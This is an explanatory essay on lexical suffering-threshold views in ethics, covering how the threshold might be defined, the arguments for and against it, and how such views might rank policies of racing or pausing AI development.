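# Lexical suffering thresholds and the choice between racing and pausing AI

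## What a suffering threshold is, and why it matters for racing or pausing AI

In ethics, a threshold view holds that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for it. It can differ from classical utilitarianism, its best-known rival, on whether a future with both great joy and terrible suffering is better than an empty one. Imagine a future in which billions of people live joyful lives and a thousand others are tortured their whole lives. Classical utilitarianism ranks this future above one in which nobody exists, provided the total happiness outweighs the suffering, but a threshold view ranks it below the empty future if the torture is bad enough to cross the threshold.

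A classical utilitarian adds up all the happiness, subtracts all the suffering and prefers the future with the larger total. The torture counts heavily against the first future, but only by a finite amount, so enough joyful lives will outweigh it. Someone who holds a threshold view prefers the empty future however many joyful lives the first one contains. That person can still think happiness is good, and prefer a joyful future without torture to an empty one.

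The two disagree about offsetting, which means making up for suffering with enough happiness that the whole is good on balance. Classical utilitarians assume that offsetting is always possible in principle. In *On purported positive goods "outweighing" suffering*, Vinding (2020) found little argument for that assumption in the classic utilitarian writers Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick. He also asked in what sense the pleasure of many people could outweigh the agony of one person who, while in agony, thinks nothing could. The lack of argument doesn't refute the assumption, but it does mean the assumption still needs support.

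### How the ranking works

Extreme suffering is suffering above the threshold, which different versions of the view put in different places. Ordinary welfare is all happiness, plus all suffering below the threshold. On a threshold view, extreme suffering has lexical priority over ordinary welfare. The term comes from dictionary order, in which "azure" comes before "baby" because a comes before b, regardless of the letters that follow.

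Write each future as a pair (E, W), where E is its amount of extreme suffering and W its ordinary welfare. Future A is better than future B if

- E_A < E_B, or
- E_A = E_B and W_A > W_B.

Say the thousand tortured lives make E equal to 1,000 and the joy makes W equal to a trillion. The full future is then (1,000, 1,000,000,000,000) and the empty one is (0, 0), so the empty future ranks higher on the first number alone. Ordinary welfare counts only when two futures contain exactly the same amount of extreme suffering. Torture and agonising illness already exist, so any two inhabited futures will probably both contain some extreme suffering, and the amounts will hardly ever be equal.

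The philosopher Andreas Mogensen gives a more careful definition. According to Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, the view is that there is some terrible level of lifetime welfare, L_tortured, such that for any population X, and any population Y made up entirely of good lives,

X ≻ X + Y + [L_tortured],

where ≻ means "is morally better than" and the last term is one life at the terrible level. Let X be nobody at all, and this becomes the opening choice: an empty world is better than any number of wonderful lives plus a single tortured one.

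Mogensen's definition compares tortured lives only with good ones. The pair ordering also makes one tortured life worse than any number of headaches. It's hard to accept the definition without this further claim, though the claim sounds much stronger. If some number of headaches were at least as bad as a tortured life, and enough joy could offset those headaches, then the same joy could offset the torture. So anyone who accepts the definition but rejects the further claim has to say that no amount of joy could offset a large enough number of headaches.

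Both formulations only rank outcomes. Mogensen points out that whether people must always bring about the best outcome is a separate question. Someone could hold a threshold view and also accept duties or rights that forbid some ways of achieving the best outcome.

An s-risk (the s is for suffering) is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all suffering so far. It is easy to confuse with extreme suffering, which a single person under torture can experience without it being an s-risk. Mild pain throughout a galaxy might be an s-risk, even though none of it would cross a threshold based on intensity.

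Maximin is a rule for choosing under uncertainty: take the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Some people who give priority to the worst suffering have said things close to this. Knutsson (2016), for example, quotes the philosopher Joseph Mendola, who would have people look "to the worst possible outcomes in evaluating actions and institutions". But a threshold view doesn't require maximin. Someone who holds one can still care a great deal about probabilities, for instance by minimising expected extreme suffering, which is the amount in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, summed over all outcomes.

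### Stronger and weaker views

Threshold views are a form of negative utilitarianism, and people often take objections to one form as objections to all of them. The usual classification comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. On the absolute version, only suffering counts. On the lexical version, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however small. The threshold version applies that rule only to suffering past some point. On the weak version, suffering counts for more than happiness, but at a finite rate. If the rate were ten to one, offsetting suffering would take ten times as much happiness as a classical utilitarian would require. With that much happiness, both views would agree that the suffering was offset.

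These views differ on variations of the opening choice. Each cell of the table compares the future at the top of its column with an empty future, assuming an arbitrarily large amount of happiness.

| View | Vast happiness, some torture | Vast happiness, one pinprick | Vast happiness, no suffering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical utilitarianism | better | better | better |
| Weak negative utilitarianism | better | better | better |
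| Threshold view | worse | better | better |
| Lexical negative utilitarianism | worse | worse | better |
| Absolute negative utilitarianism | worse | worse | exactly as good |

Ord thinks people retreat from the lexical version to a threshold because of the pinprick case. He imagines a utopia where someone pricks a thumb on a rose thorn and finds the smell of the rose well worth it. On the lexical version, people ought to destroy every joy in that utopia if doing so would prevent the prick, which hardly anyone wants to defend. A threshold view avoids this conclusion, but its defenders have to say at what point between a thorn prick and torture suffering becomes too bad for any amount of happiness to outweigh.

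### Where the view comes from

Most later writers quote a sentence by the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that, morally, "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure". He was objecting to treating pain as negative pleasure on one continuous scale. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the remark was part of a political argument that misery is easier to identify and agree on than happiness, and that governments pursuing a grand ideal of happiness tend to excuse cruelty in the process.

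Read literally, Popper's sentence covers every pain, even a pinprick, so it isn't a threshold view. Writers disagree about how far Popper meant it as ethics. Ord treats reducing suffering as one of three principles that Popper offered as rules of thumb for public policy. Vinding's 2022 reply, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”*, makes the better case. It points out that the sentence and the three principles come from different notes in the book, and that Popper elsewhere called the fight against suffering a duty. Both sides agree that Popper was not a utilitarian.

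The name "negative utilitarianism" comes from R. N. Smart's 1958 note *Negative Utilitarianism*, which argues that a ruler who held the view would have a duty to destroy the human race painlessly. Smart was attacking the version in which only suffering counts. Ord named the threshold version "Lexical Threshold NU" in 2013, though the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Negative utilitarianism* also cites the writer Brian Tomasik for the same year. Smart and Ord both wanted people to reject the views they named, which may partly explain why the names are off-putting.

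Ord wrote that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. That was too strong. Knutsson's reply lists several who supported it or something close, among them Ingemar Hedenius, a Swedish philosopher who thought some evils so bad that he could not see how any amount of good might counterbalance them. The people whose names come up most often in the current debate don't hold quite the same position:

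- Clark Wolf thinks happiness has value of its own but doesn't cancel suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering lists this under the full lexical version, so Wolf is stricter than a threshold view requires.
- Jamie Mayerfeld is better described as a sympathiser. Vinding's 2020 essay cites Mayerfeld's book *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* for the claim that the most extreme suffering matters more than anything else, but the later critique files the same book under weak views.
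- Simon Knutsson has defended threshold views against Ord, chiefly by denying that a threshold has to be sharp.
- Magnus Vinding defends a view of this kind in the book *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020).
- Aaron Bergman, who writes for the effective altruism community, argues that a utilitarian can consistently hold that some suffering is beyond offsetting.

*The weight of suffering* derives the threshold view from premises that many people find plausible, but Mogensen says outright that he doesn't claim anyone should accept it. The paper examines the drawbacks of accepting the conclusion and of giving up each premise.

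### Racing and pausing in late 2026

Racing means developing more capable AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of rivals. It is official policy in the United States. The government's page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In mid-September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down. The next day, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

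A country can race to build AI even if its rival isn't racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and warn that the United States could provoke it into doing so. Some of what politicians call the race is a contest for sales, which a country could win without building AI more capable than it already has. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American models because they were worried about economic security.

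Pausing means halting the development of more capable AI for a time, and it matters a good deal who halts. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban goes further than a pause, but this one would halt development in only one country, since Congress can't legislate for laboratories in China.

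The most detailed plan for an agreed halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would forbid new training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and keep all sizeable clusters of AI chips in facilities open to inspectors. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum, so the limit would have prohibited training at a scale already reached that year.

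Company leaders have since moved partway toward a pause. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI asked rival laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safety methods improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Anthropic has also called for limits (Euronews, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI*). OpenAI's proposal would lead to a pause only once a system reached the limit.

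Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet. So a pause by one party mostly affects who builds the most capable AI first, whereas an agreed pause affects when anybody builds it. A threshold view could therefore favour one kind of pause and oppose the other.

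### What the comparison of extinction with survival leaves out

People who argue about whether to race or pause AI usually ask which policy makes human extinction less likely. Scher and colleagues base their case on the claim that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Rendall and colleagues also give weight to war and to being overtaken by a rival, but they add a new danger, loss of control over AI, which they describe as a threat to human survival.

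Dividing futures into survival and extinction is a reasonable simplification for someone who thinks enough happiness can offset any suffering and who expects the future to be good on the whole. On a threshold view, it leaves out the information that matters most. "Survival" covers both a flourishing world with almost no agony and a permanent tyranny with torture on an industrial scale. An empty future ranks below a happy one that is free of extreme suffering, but above the tyranny. "Extinction" is ambiguous too, because the future isn't empty if humans die out and the AI systems that replaced them create minds that can suffer.

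Scher and colleagues rank police-state oppression among the lesser risks of advanced AI because humanity could probably survive it. On a threshold view, the victims' survival may make it one of the worst possible outcomes.

Counting only extinctions and applying a suffering threshold can favor opposite policies, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose policy A has a 10% chance of causing extinction and policy B a 5% chance, and that extinction would leave behind nothing that can suffer. Suppose also that 1% of the surviving futures under A contain mass torture, against 2% under B, and that no other futures contain extreme suffering. The chance of mass torture is then 0.9% under A (90% × 1%) and 1.9% under B (95% × 2%). Anyone who counts only extinctions chooses B. If the torture would be equally bad in both cases, someone who holds a threshold view and goes by expected extreme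 suffering chooses A, even though A is twice as likely to cause extinction.

Nobody has figures like these for the real policies, and getting from the definition to a verdict takes several steps, each depending on the one before. Someone applying the view has to specify which suffering crosses the threshold, then check whether any threshold can withstand the arguments against it. Since nobody knows how racing or pausing would turn out, they also need a rule for ranking risky options, and under such a rule tiny probabilities of extreme suffering could end up deciding every comparison. After resolving that problem as well as they can, they can estimate how racing and pausing could each lead to extreme suffering, and compare the two. The last step is to consider the question Smart raised in 1958, which is whether anyone who reasons this way should prefer extinction to both.

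## Specifying which suffering crosses the threshold

Two people who both hold a threshold view can rank the same futures in opposite orders. The pair ordering puts extreme suffering first, but it doesn't define what counts as one unit of extreme suffering, and it can't rank anything without that definition.

### The (S, H) model

Aaron Bergman gives the pair ordering in about its simplest form. A world is a pair (S, H). S is a whole number, zero or more, which counts instances of extreme suffering. H is any whole number, positive or negative, which records ordinary welfare. To combine two groups of people, add their pairs component by component:

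(S₁, H₁) + (S₂, H₂) = (S₁ + S₂, H₁ + H₂).

Lower S still ranks higher, and H breaks ties. Bergman built the model as a counterexample. It adds up everyone's welfare impartially, as utilitarians want, but offsetting fails.

It fails when we add one instance of extreme suffering and x units of happiness to a world at (3, 50). The result, (4, 50 + x), is worse however large x is, because 4 is more than 3.

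The weak version of negative utilitarianism can't reproduce this ordering, because it gives each instance of suffering only a finite weight against happiness. If each instance counted as much as a trillion units of happiness, any x above a trillion would outweigh the extra one.

The model leaves open whether one instance is a second of agony, an unbroken hour of it or a ruined life.

### Moments, stretches and whole lives

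For Bergman, suffering crosses the threshold when it feels intense enough at a given moment. A possible example is an attack of cluster headache, a condition so painful that some people who have it harm themselves for relief. At a fixed intensity, Bergman thinks duration and the number of sufferers count in the ordinary way, so agony that feels twice as long is twice as bad.

On Jamie Mayerfeld's view, suffering must be intense enough and last long enough to cross the threshold. Vinding (2020) points out in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* that such a view can take several forms. One person might have to experience all the required minutes of torment, or experience them without interruption, or the minutes might add up across different people. Ten people in agony for six minutes each would count as an hour of agony only on the last of these.

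Mogensen sets the threshold at a level of lifetime welfare. Someone who endures a week of torture and then has fifty happy years may have a life well worth living, in which case the week does not count as extreme suffering. A life of unrelieved misery could fall below the threshold even if no hour of it was as bad as torture. Mogensen assumes only that lifetime welfare levels can be ranked and have a zero point, which leaves open how the moments of a life combine to determine its level.

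The threshold could also apply to total suffering across people, so that one tortured life doesn't cross it but a billion such lives might. This version has its own problems, which are easier to see with an example.

### Three populations ranked three ways

Take three populations of ten people each.

- In A, nine people have excellent lives, worth 100 each. The tenth endures ten unbroken hours of torture but otherwise lives well, and that life comes to 60.
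- In B, everyone goes through one minute of pain as intense as the torture in A, and every life comes to 50.
- In C, nobody ever feels pain that intense, but constant milder misery brings every life down to −80.

Total welfare is 960 in A, 500 in B and −800 in C, so a classical utilitarian ranks them in that order. The table shows the rankings under three versions of a threshold view.

| What adds one unit to S | S in A | S in B | S in C | Ranking, best first |
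| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One minute at torture intensity | 600 | 10 | 0 | C, B, A |
| One person who spends an unbroken hour or more at torture intensity | 1 | 0 | 0 | B, C, A |
| One life below −50 | 0 | 0 | 10 | A, B, C |

If suffering is measured by the unbroken hour, neither B nor C has any above the threshold, so the choice between them depends on ordinary welfare. If it is measured over a whole life, A and B tie, and A ranks above B because it has more ordinary welfare.

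Counting minutes and counting lives give opposite rankings. C, which is something like a police state that makes everyone miserable but tortures nobody, is the best of the three worlds if S counts minutes of torture and the worst if S counts wretched lives. Anyone asking whether a threshold view favours racing or pausing AI has to choose between these versions first, because futures with advanced AI could contain either torture or many wretched lives.

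Counting lives gives the same ranking as classical utilitarianism here, but the two rankings can easily differ. If C had a thousand more people, each with a life worth 100, its total would rise to 99,200, far above A's. A classical utilitarian would then rank C first, though the threshold view would still rank it last.

### What extreme suffering outranks

Someone might think that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, or that torture is worse than any number of headaches. Knutsson (2016) treats these as separate ideas with separate defenders. Brian Tomasik's 2013 essay *Three types of negative utilitarianism* combines them in one definition. Its example is a minute in a brazen bull, a hollow bronze statue in which torturers roasted their victims. On this definition, that minute may be worse than any number of stubbed toes and too bad for any number of happy experiences to outweigh.

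The (S, H) model also puts both happiness and milder suffering, such as headaches, into H, so severe suffering outranks both. It therefore favours a policy that would prevent one case of torture but cause a billion headaches. If severe suffering outranked only happiness, the headaches could be worse than the torture.

Knutsson also asks whether extreme suffering outranks every good or only happiness. Mayerfeld holds that the lifelong bliss of any number of people can't counterbalance one person's lifelong torture, but Knutsson doesn't know whether Mayerfeld thinks some other good could. Someone who thinks that knowledge or the survival of humanity has value of its own could accept everything Mayerfeld says about bliss and still think a future with some torture in it is good on balance. The (S, H) model can't represent such a good because it includes only welfare.

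### One instance or many

In *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, Vinding adapts two definitions from the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz:

- A bad e is **strongly inferior** to a bad e′ if a single e is worse than any number of e′.
- A bad e is **weakly inferior** to a bad e′ if, for some number m, m instances of e are worse than any number of e′.

Under strong inferiority, one second of torment is worse than a trillion years of pain from a stubbed toe. Under weak inferiority, some amount of torment, perhaps an hour, is worse than any amount of toe pain, but a single second might not be. The (S, H) model assumes strong inferiority, since one unit of S outranks everything in H.

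Weak inferiority sounds more reasonable, and most people drawn to threshold views would probably prefer it, but it is hard to maintain when the instances are whole lives. Nebel, in *Totalism Without Repugnance*, and Mogensen both use an argument from Karsten Klint Jensen to show that it implies strong inferiority under three assumptions. Completeness means that of any two populations, one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Separability means that adding the same people to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the ranking.

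Suppose ten tortured lives are worse than any number of mildly bad lives, but one tortured life is not worse than a million mildly bad ones. By completeness, one tortured life is then at least as good as a million mildly bad ones.

1. Add a tortured life to both sides. Two tortured lives are at least as good as a million mild lives plus one tortured life.
2. Go back to the original comparison and add a million mild lives to both sides. A million mild lives plus one tortured life are at least as good as two million mild lives.
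3. By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as two million mild lives.
4. Keep going in the same way until ten tortured lives are at least as good as ten million mild lives.

That contradicts the starting point, on which ten tortured lives were worse than any number of mild ones. The particular numbers don't matter.

Anyone who wants weak inferiority between lives has to give up another principle. Neither Nebel nor Mogensen is willing to give up transitivity. Someone could give up separability by letting each additional mildly bad life add less badness than the one before, so that the total never passes a ceiling. But then the badness of adding a mildly bad life today depends on how many such lives there have already been, including those in ancient Egypt. Mogensen quotes Derek Parfit's objection to views of this kind, which is that Egyptology can't be relevant to whether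 people should have children.

Nebel gives up completeness. Write i for a population's total on the dimension of welfare that matters most, and t for its total on the trivial one. In the simpler version of the proposal, X is at least as good as Y if

- i_X − i_Y > Δ, or
- i_X ≥ i_Y and t_X ≥ t_Y,

where Δ is some fixed amount. When the important totals differ by Δ or less and the trivial totals point the other way, neither population is better and they aren't equally good either. Nebel imagines a choice between relieving a prisoner of some years-long torture and relieving many people of minor headaches. If the torture at stake is only a few hours, and enough people have headaches, either choice is permissible. If it is a year, relieving the headaches is wrong however many people have them.

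If Δ is 1,000 minutes of torture, this ordering doesn't rank any of A, B and C against each other, because the largest difference in torture is 600 minutes and in every pair the population with less torture also has less ordinary welfare. Nebel adds a second threshold so that trifling losses of ordinary welfare can't prevent a ranking, but large losses still can. This more moderate view may well leave two AI policies unranked.

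The collapse argument is weaker within a single life. The value of one person's life plausibly doesn't depend on who else exists, but it is much harder to treat the fiftieth minute of torture as separate from the first forty-nine, which have already worn the victim down. So it is easier to defend a threshold between a minute and an hour of one person's torment than a threshold between one victim and ten.

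### Sharp lines, blurred lines and Bergman's curve

Justin Klocksiem, quoted by Knutsson, draws a sharp line between discomfort, such as a mosquito bite, and genuine pain, such as a skinned knee. A sharp line needn't mean a sudden jump in how bad the experience feels. In *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, Vinding (2022) offers a toy model in which one brain circuit produces discomfort and another produces pain. The line is the point where the pain circuit first becomes active. That activity can start faint and build slowly, but even the faintest activity adds a new dimension of badness.

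Vinding prefers a view with no sharp line, in which one state can outrank another to a degree between 0 and 1. In a series of 101 states of suffering, each slightly milder than the last, each state might outrank the next to degree 0.01. If the degrees add up, the worst state outranks the sixth to degree 0.05 and the last to degree 1, so torment fully outranks mild discomfort even though no state comes close to fully outranking the next. This version no longer fits the (S, H) model, in which an experience either adds to S or doesn't.

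Bergman keeps a threshold but changes how suffering below it trades off against happiness. Bergman proposes measuring both by physical proxies, such as the number of neurons engaged in pain signalling, and defines Φ(s) as the amount of the happiness proxy that would offset an amount s of the suffering proxy. Bergman claims that Φ(s) grows without limit as s approaches the threshold.

Bergman doesn't commit to a formula, but a simple one illustrates the idea. Put the threshold at 5 and let Φ(s) = s / (5 − s) be the happiness needed to offset suffering of s. Offsetting suffering of 4 then takes 4 units of happiness, suffering of 4.9 takes 49, suffering of 4.999 takes 4,999, and at 5 no finite amount is enough. On a cruder threshold view, 10 units might still be enough just below the threshold, even though no finite amount is enough once suffering reaches it.

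Only so much happiness can ever exist, because resources and the number of minds are limited. If the limit were 49 units in the example above, nothing could offset suffering beyond 4.9. The practical threshold is therefore lower than the theoretical one, and people who disagree about whether offsetting some agony would take infinite happiness or just an astronomical amount may agree about every real decision.

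Bergman gives little argument for the curve beyond its intuitive appeal, and the curve smooths only the amount of happiness needed to offset suffering. However steeply it rises, a single instance of suffering above the threshold is still worse than any number of instances just below it. Whether that ranking is defensible is a question about thresholds in general.

### Asking the person who suffers

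Writers often describe the threshold in terms of a stimulus, such as the temperature of a hot object. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, argues that this makes threshold views look sillier than they are. Touching something at 200 °C for a split second may not hurt, while touching something at 50 °C for a long time would become far worse than uncomfortable. The threshold should be defined by the experience, and that raises the question of which feature of the experience marks it.

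The best-known answer is in Tomasik's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (2015). In its thought experiment, someone in pain has two buttons, "continue" and "stop", and will later receive something they value if they continue. Their suffering crosses the threshold if at any moment they would press "stop" and give up the reward. Otherwise it is bearable, and happiness can offset it. Vinding points out that, on a test like this, pain of constant intensity can be bearable at first and become unbearable later, so the test accounts for duration without anyone having to choose a number of minutes.

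In *Three types of negative utilitarianism*, Tomasik imagines offering someone a large reward for spending a minute in hot water, with a button to get out early. A perfect simulation of that person (which Tomasik says would be extremely unethical to run) might press the button at 55, 57 and 58 °C and at everything above 60 °C, but not at 56 °C. The pattern changes with the reward, the person's mood and the length of the ordeal.

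A pinprick with no reward attached would also fail the test, since nobody has a selfish reason to put up with it. To fix this, Tomasik supposes that the sufferer will later live through all the pleasures and pains in the world, and asks whether that prospect would be enough for them to accept the pain. Most people would accept a pinprick on those terms but refuse sufficiently extreme pain. But someone who doesn't care about future pleasure would still refuse the pinprick, and it's odd to treat that person's pinprick as more serious than anyone else's.

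Whether suffering crosses the threshold also depends on when the question is asked. Bergman imagines a perfectly rational and fully informed being who will live through everyone's experiences, and asks what that being would agree to. Tomasik asks the person in the middle of the agony, and admits that there is no impartial point from which to judge. A calm person might accept an hour of torture for a thousand years of bliss and then, ten minutes in, give up all the bliss to make the pain stop. Tomasik's test would count that hour as extreme suffering, but Bergman's imagined being might not if it thought the trade worth making.

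Some of Tomasik's readers noticed that the test also works in reverse. A pleasure could be so intense that someone experiencing it would accept any amount of later suffering to prolong it. By the same logic, no suffering could outweigh that pleasure. Tomasik replies that giving suffering priority fits their own emotional intuitions better, but this means the test can't show that suffering deserves priority. At most, people who already think it does can use the test to decide which suffering crosses the threshold.

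Many animals, and perhaps many digital minds, couldn't understand the offer. Tomasik lists this as an obstacle, and it's a serious one for AI because there might be very many simple digital minds. A threshold based on intensity avoids this problem in principle, but it requires working out how intense an unfamiliar mind's suffering is.

### Very brief agony

If intensity alone determines which suffering crosses the threshold, a nanosecond of agony outweighs all the joy there will ever be. Bergman initially intended to accept this conclusion, but lost confidence and now treats it as an open question.

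Part of the difficulty is that pain takes time to build up in the nervous system, so a nanosecond with a hand on a hot pan doesn't feel like a nanosecond from the middle of an hour with it there. Some of the troubling cases may therefore be impossible, at least for humans. But even supposing the brief experience is just as intense, Bergman still has the sense that its shortness matters. The consent test doesn't help, since a nanosecond is over before anyone could press a button.

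Requiring a minimum duration avoids the absurdity but adds a second threshold with its own awkward cases. If only an unbroken hour counts, a torturer who takes a short break every 59 minutes never adds to S. Adding up the minutes across breaks fixes this, but then very short moments count again if there are enough of them.

If the threshold includes a minimum duration, digital minds would make it important whether that duration is measured in experienced or ordinary time. Mogensen notes in *Welfare and felt duration* that such minds might experience far more time than we do in the same ordinary period, so a few seconds of pain could be like many hours of it for us. It seems intuitive that experienced time is what matters for welfare, though that is open to dispute. With a one-hour minimum, ten seconds of agony in a fast digital mind might meet the threshold in experienced time but fall far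 short in ordinary time.

### A line too low or too high

If someone put the line at Klocksiem's boundary and said that no happiness can offset genuine pain, a skinned knee would count as extreme suffering. (Klocksiem claims only that enough genuine pain is worse than any amount of discomfort.) Happiness would then almost never affect the ranking, and the view would hardly differ in practice from the lexical version. As it stands, the (S, H) model would also count a skinned knee as much as being burned alive, because it adds one to S for each instance.

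Raising the line creates the opposite problem. Mogensen observes that someone could set it so high that nobody can be sure any life will ever be that bad. S would then probably be zero in every future, and ordinary welfare would decide nearly everything, much as it does for a classical utilitarian. Being burned alive might fall below that line, so enough happiness could offset it. Preventing even one hour of suffering above the line would still be worth putting a trillion people through agony just below it.

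Another way to raise the threshold is to require a large number of victims, but this makes less difference than it seems to. Mogensen considers a threshold of ten billion tortured lives, at which point no amount of happiness can make up for them. One estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10^28. If each had a one in 10^18 chance of a tortured life, the expected number of tortured lives would be ten billion.

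Tomasik's definition allows for more than one threshold, which would at least separate skinned knees from torture. A world could then be represented as a triple: instances of unbearable agony, instances of serious pain, and everything else. But any difference in the count of agony settles the comparison between two worlds. If the top threshold is so high that nothing ever crosses it, comparisons depend first on the count of serious pain, and the problem of a low threshold returns.

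## Arguments for and against any threshold

People who place the threshold at different points all assume that one exists. Most of them start from a strong reaction to an imagined trade between agony and happiness. Bergman described such a trade with unusual care in 2025.

### Seventy years of torture

Bergman offers the trade to the perfectly rational, fully informed being who will live through everyone's experiences, and assumes that this being is an egoist. The egoist can have any amount of happiness, lasting until the heat death of the universe if necessary, but must first go through 70 years of the worst conceivable torture, with no numbness or sense of meaning to make it easier to bear. A classical utilitarian would say that whatever is best for this egoist is also morally best, since the egoist's pleasures and pains are all the pleasures and pains there are.

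Bergman would refuse the deal, and thinks a perfectly rational Bergman would too. At least one reader of the essay would accept it without hesitation. Bergman describes the case as an intuition pump rather than a proof, and hopes that any remaining disagreement will be about whether a person would take the deal.

Some readers would refuse the deal themselves but suspect that the egoist would accept it and that their own refusal is a bias. Bergman replies that they must think the bias survives a setup designed to remove it. But the setup removes biases only from the egoist. The reader still has to guess what the egoist would choose, and humans are bad at grasping large numbers. Refusing 10^100 years of bliss may feel no harder than refusing ten billion years, though the first is vastly longer. Someone whose feelings don't register that difference can't tell whether no amount of happiness would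 be enough, as a threshold view requires, or whether it would take more than they can picture.

A further problem is that Bergman's egoist cares about pleasure and suffering in exact proportion to their significance. A classical utilitarian, who thinks all suffering has finite significance, will conclude that the egoist accepts, and nothing in the setup shows otherwise. The case is good for revealing what people already believe about agony, but it gives them little reason to change their minds.

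Evolution may also explain the refusal. A predator can end an animal's chance of reproducing in seconds, but the animal can only improve that chance slowly. Natural selection would therefore favour animals that treat the worst pain as more urgent than any pleasure, whether or not the pain matters more. Bergman gives this argument some weight, but points out that evolution also shaped moral intuitions that most people think are at least partly right.

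Mayerfeld appeals to a different kind of case, found in Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas". The happiness of a city depends on the misery of one child in a cellar, and a few citizens leave when they learn of it. Many readers sympathise with them. Mogensen doubts that this shows any belief in a threshold, because leaving does nothing for the child. Those who leave seem to be refusing to take part in a wrong. The reaction fades when Mogensen imagines the child in a far-off country, where its suffering no longer supports the city but relieving it would still destroy the city's happiness. Bergman's case of the egoist avoids this difficulty, since nobody in it uses anybody else.

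### What people in agony report

One cluster headache patient quoted by Bergman compares an attack to someone pushing a pencil into the eyeball and never stopping, and recalls thinking of jumping off a building. People with akathisia, an unbearable restlessness, have called it worse than hell. Bergman thinks such reports deserve a lot of weight, because people usually theorise about extreme suffering while comfortable, language conveys little of it, and even people who have experienced it can't recreate it in memory.

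This is a good reason to think that most people underestimate how bad extreme suffering is, but it doesn't show that no amount of happiness could offset it. A patient can report during an attack that nothing in their life so far would make up for it, but they have never felt the happiness that Bergman's egoist could have. Critics of threshold views add that human brains may be capable of more intense pain than pleasure, and that future technology could change this. If so, the reports would reflect a limit on present-day happiness.

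The same patient gets through the attacks by remembering that they will end and won't return for three to five years. Bergman warns against taking this as evidence that the rest of the patient's life makes up for the pain, since patients who killed themselves during an attack can't be interviewed.

### From bad lives to a threshold

Mogensen's argument doesn't start from any trade between torture and bliss. It starts from comparisons among bad lives, and in particular from lives that are almost but not quite worth living, which we can call lousy lives. It has two main premises:

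- **The agony premise.** Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives.
- **The outweighing premise.** However many good lives we add to a population, adding enough bad lives alongside them makes things worse overall, even if each bad life is only slightly bad.

Someone who denies the agony premise will probably have to accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. In Tim Mulgan's version, which many people find very hard to believe, ten billion long lives of unbroken agony are better than some vast number of lousy lives.

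The argument also assumes completeness, transitivity and separability, the three principles behind Jensen's collapse argument. It then goes as follows.

1. By the agony premise, some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives. The collapse argument brings that number down to one, so a single tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives.
2. Take any population and add a trillion wonderful lives. By the outweighing premise, some number of lousy lives, say 10^20, would turn the whole addition into a change for the worse.
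3. Now swap the 10^20 lousy lives for one tortured life. By step 1 and separability, this makes things worse still.
4. By transitivity, adding a trillion wonderful lives and one tortured life leaves the population worse than it was at the start.

In symbols, with X for the original population, Y for the wonderful lives and n for the number of lousy lives,

X ≻ X + Y + n[L_lousy] ≻ X + Y + [L_tortured].

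The same steps work for any number of wonderful lives, so no number of them can offset the tortured life.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up one of the five assumptions. Mogensen won't give up transitivity, and giving up separability faces Parfit's Egyptology objection. Giving up completeness only weakens the conclusion. Without it, nobody can prove that adding a trillion wonderful lives and one tortured life makes a population worse, but Mogensen shows that the result still isn't at least as good as the original population. With enough tortured lives, it is worse.

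Rejecting the agony premise is easier for classical utilitarians, who already accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion because enough small negative numbers add up to a worse total than any single large one. Mogensen also mentions three population ethicists, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, who can't see what is repugnant about the conclusion.

The remaining option is to reject the outweighing premise and say that some lives are so good that adding them would justify any number of lousy ones. Such a view might give lexical priority to deep goods such as autonomy and meaning, which lousy lives neither have nor damage. Mogensen thinks the truth of the premise could decide whether the world is now good on balance. American farms raised nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and their lives may have been slightly worse than nothing. Enough such lives could outweigh the best human ones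 if the premise is true, but perhaps no number could if it is false.

But this option replaces one kind of lexical priority with another. Someone who keeps completeness, transitivity and separability can avoid lexical priority altogether only by accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion.

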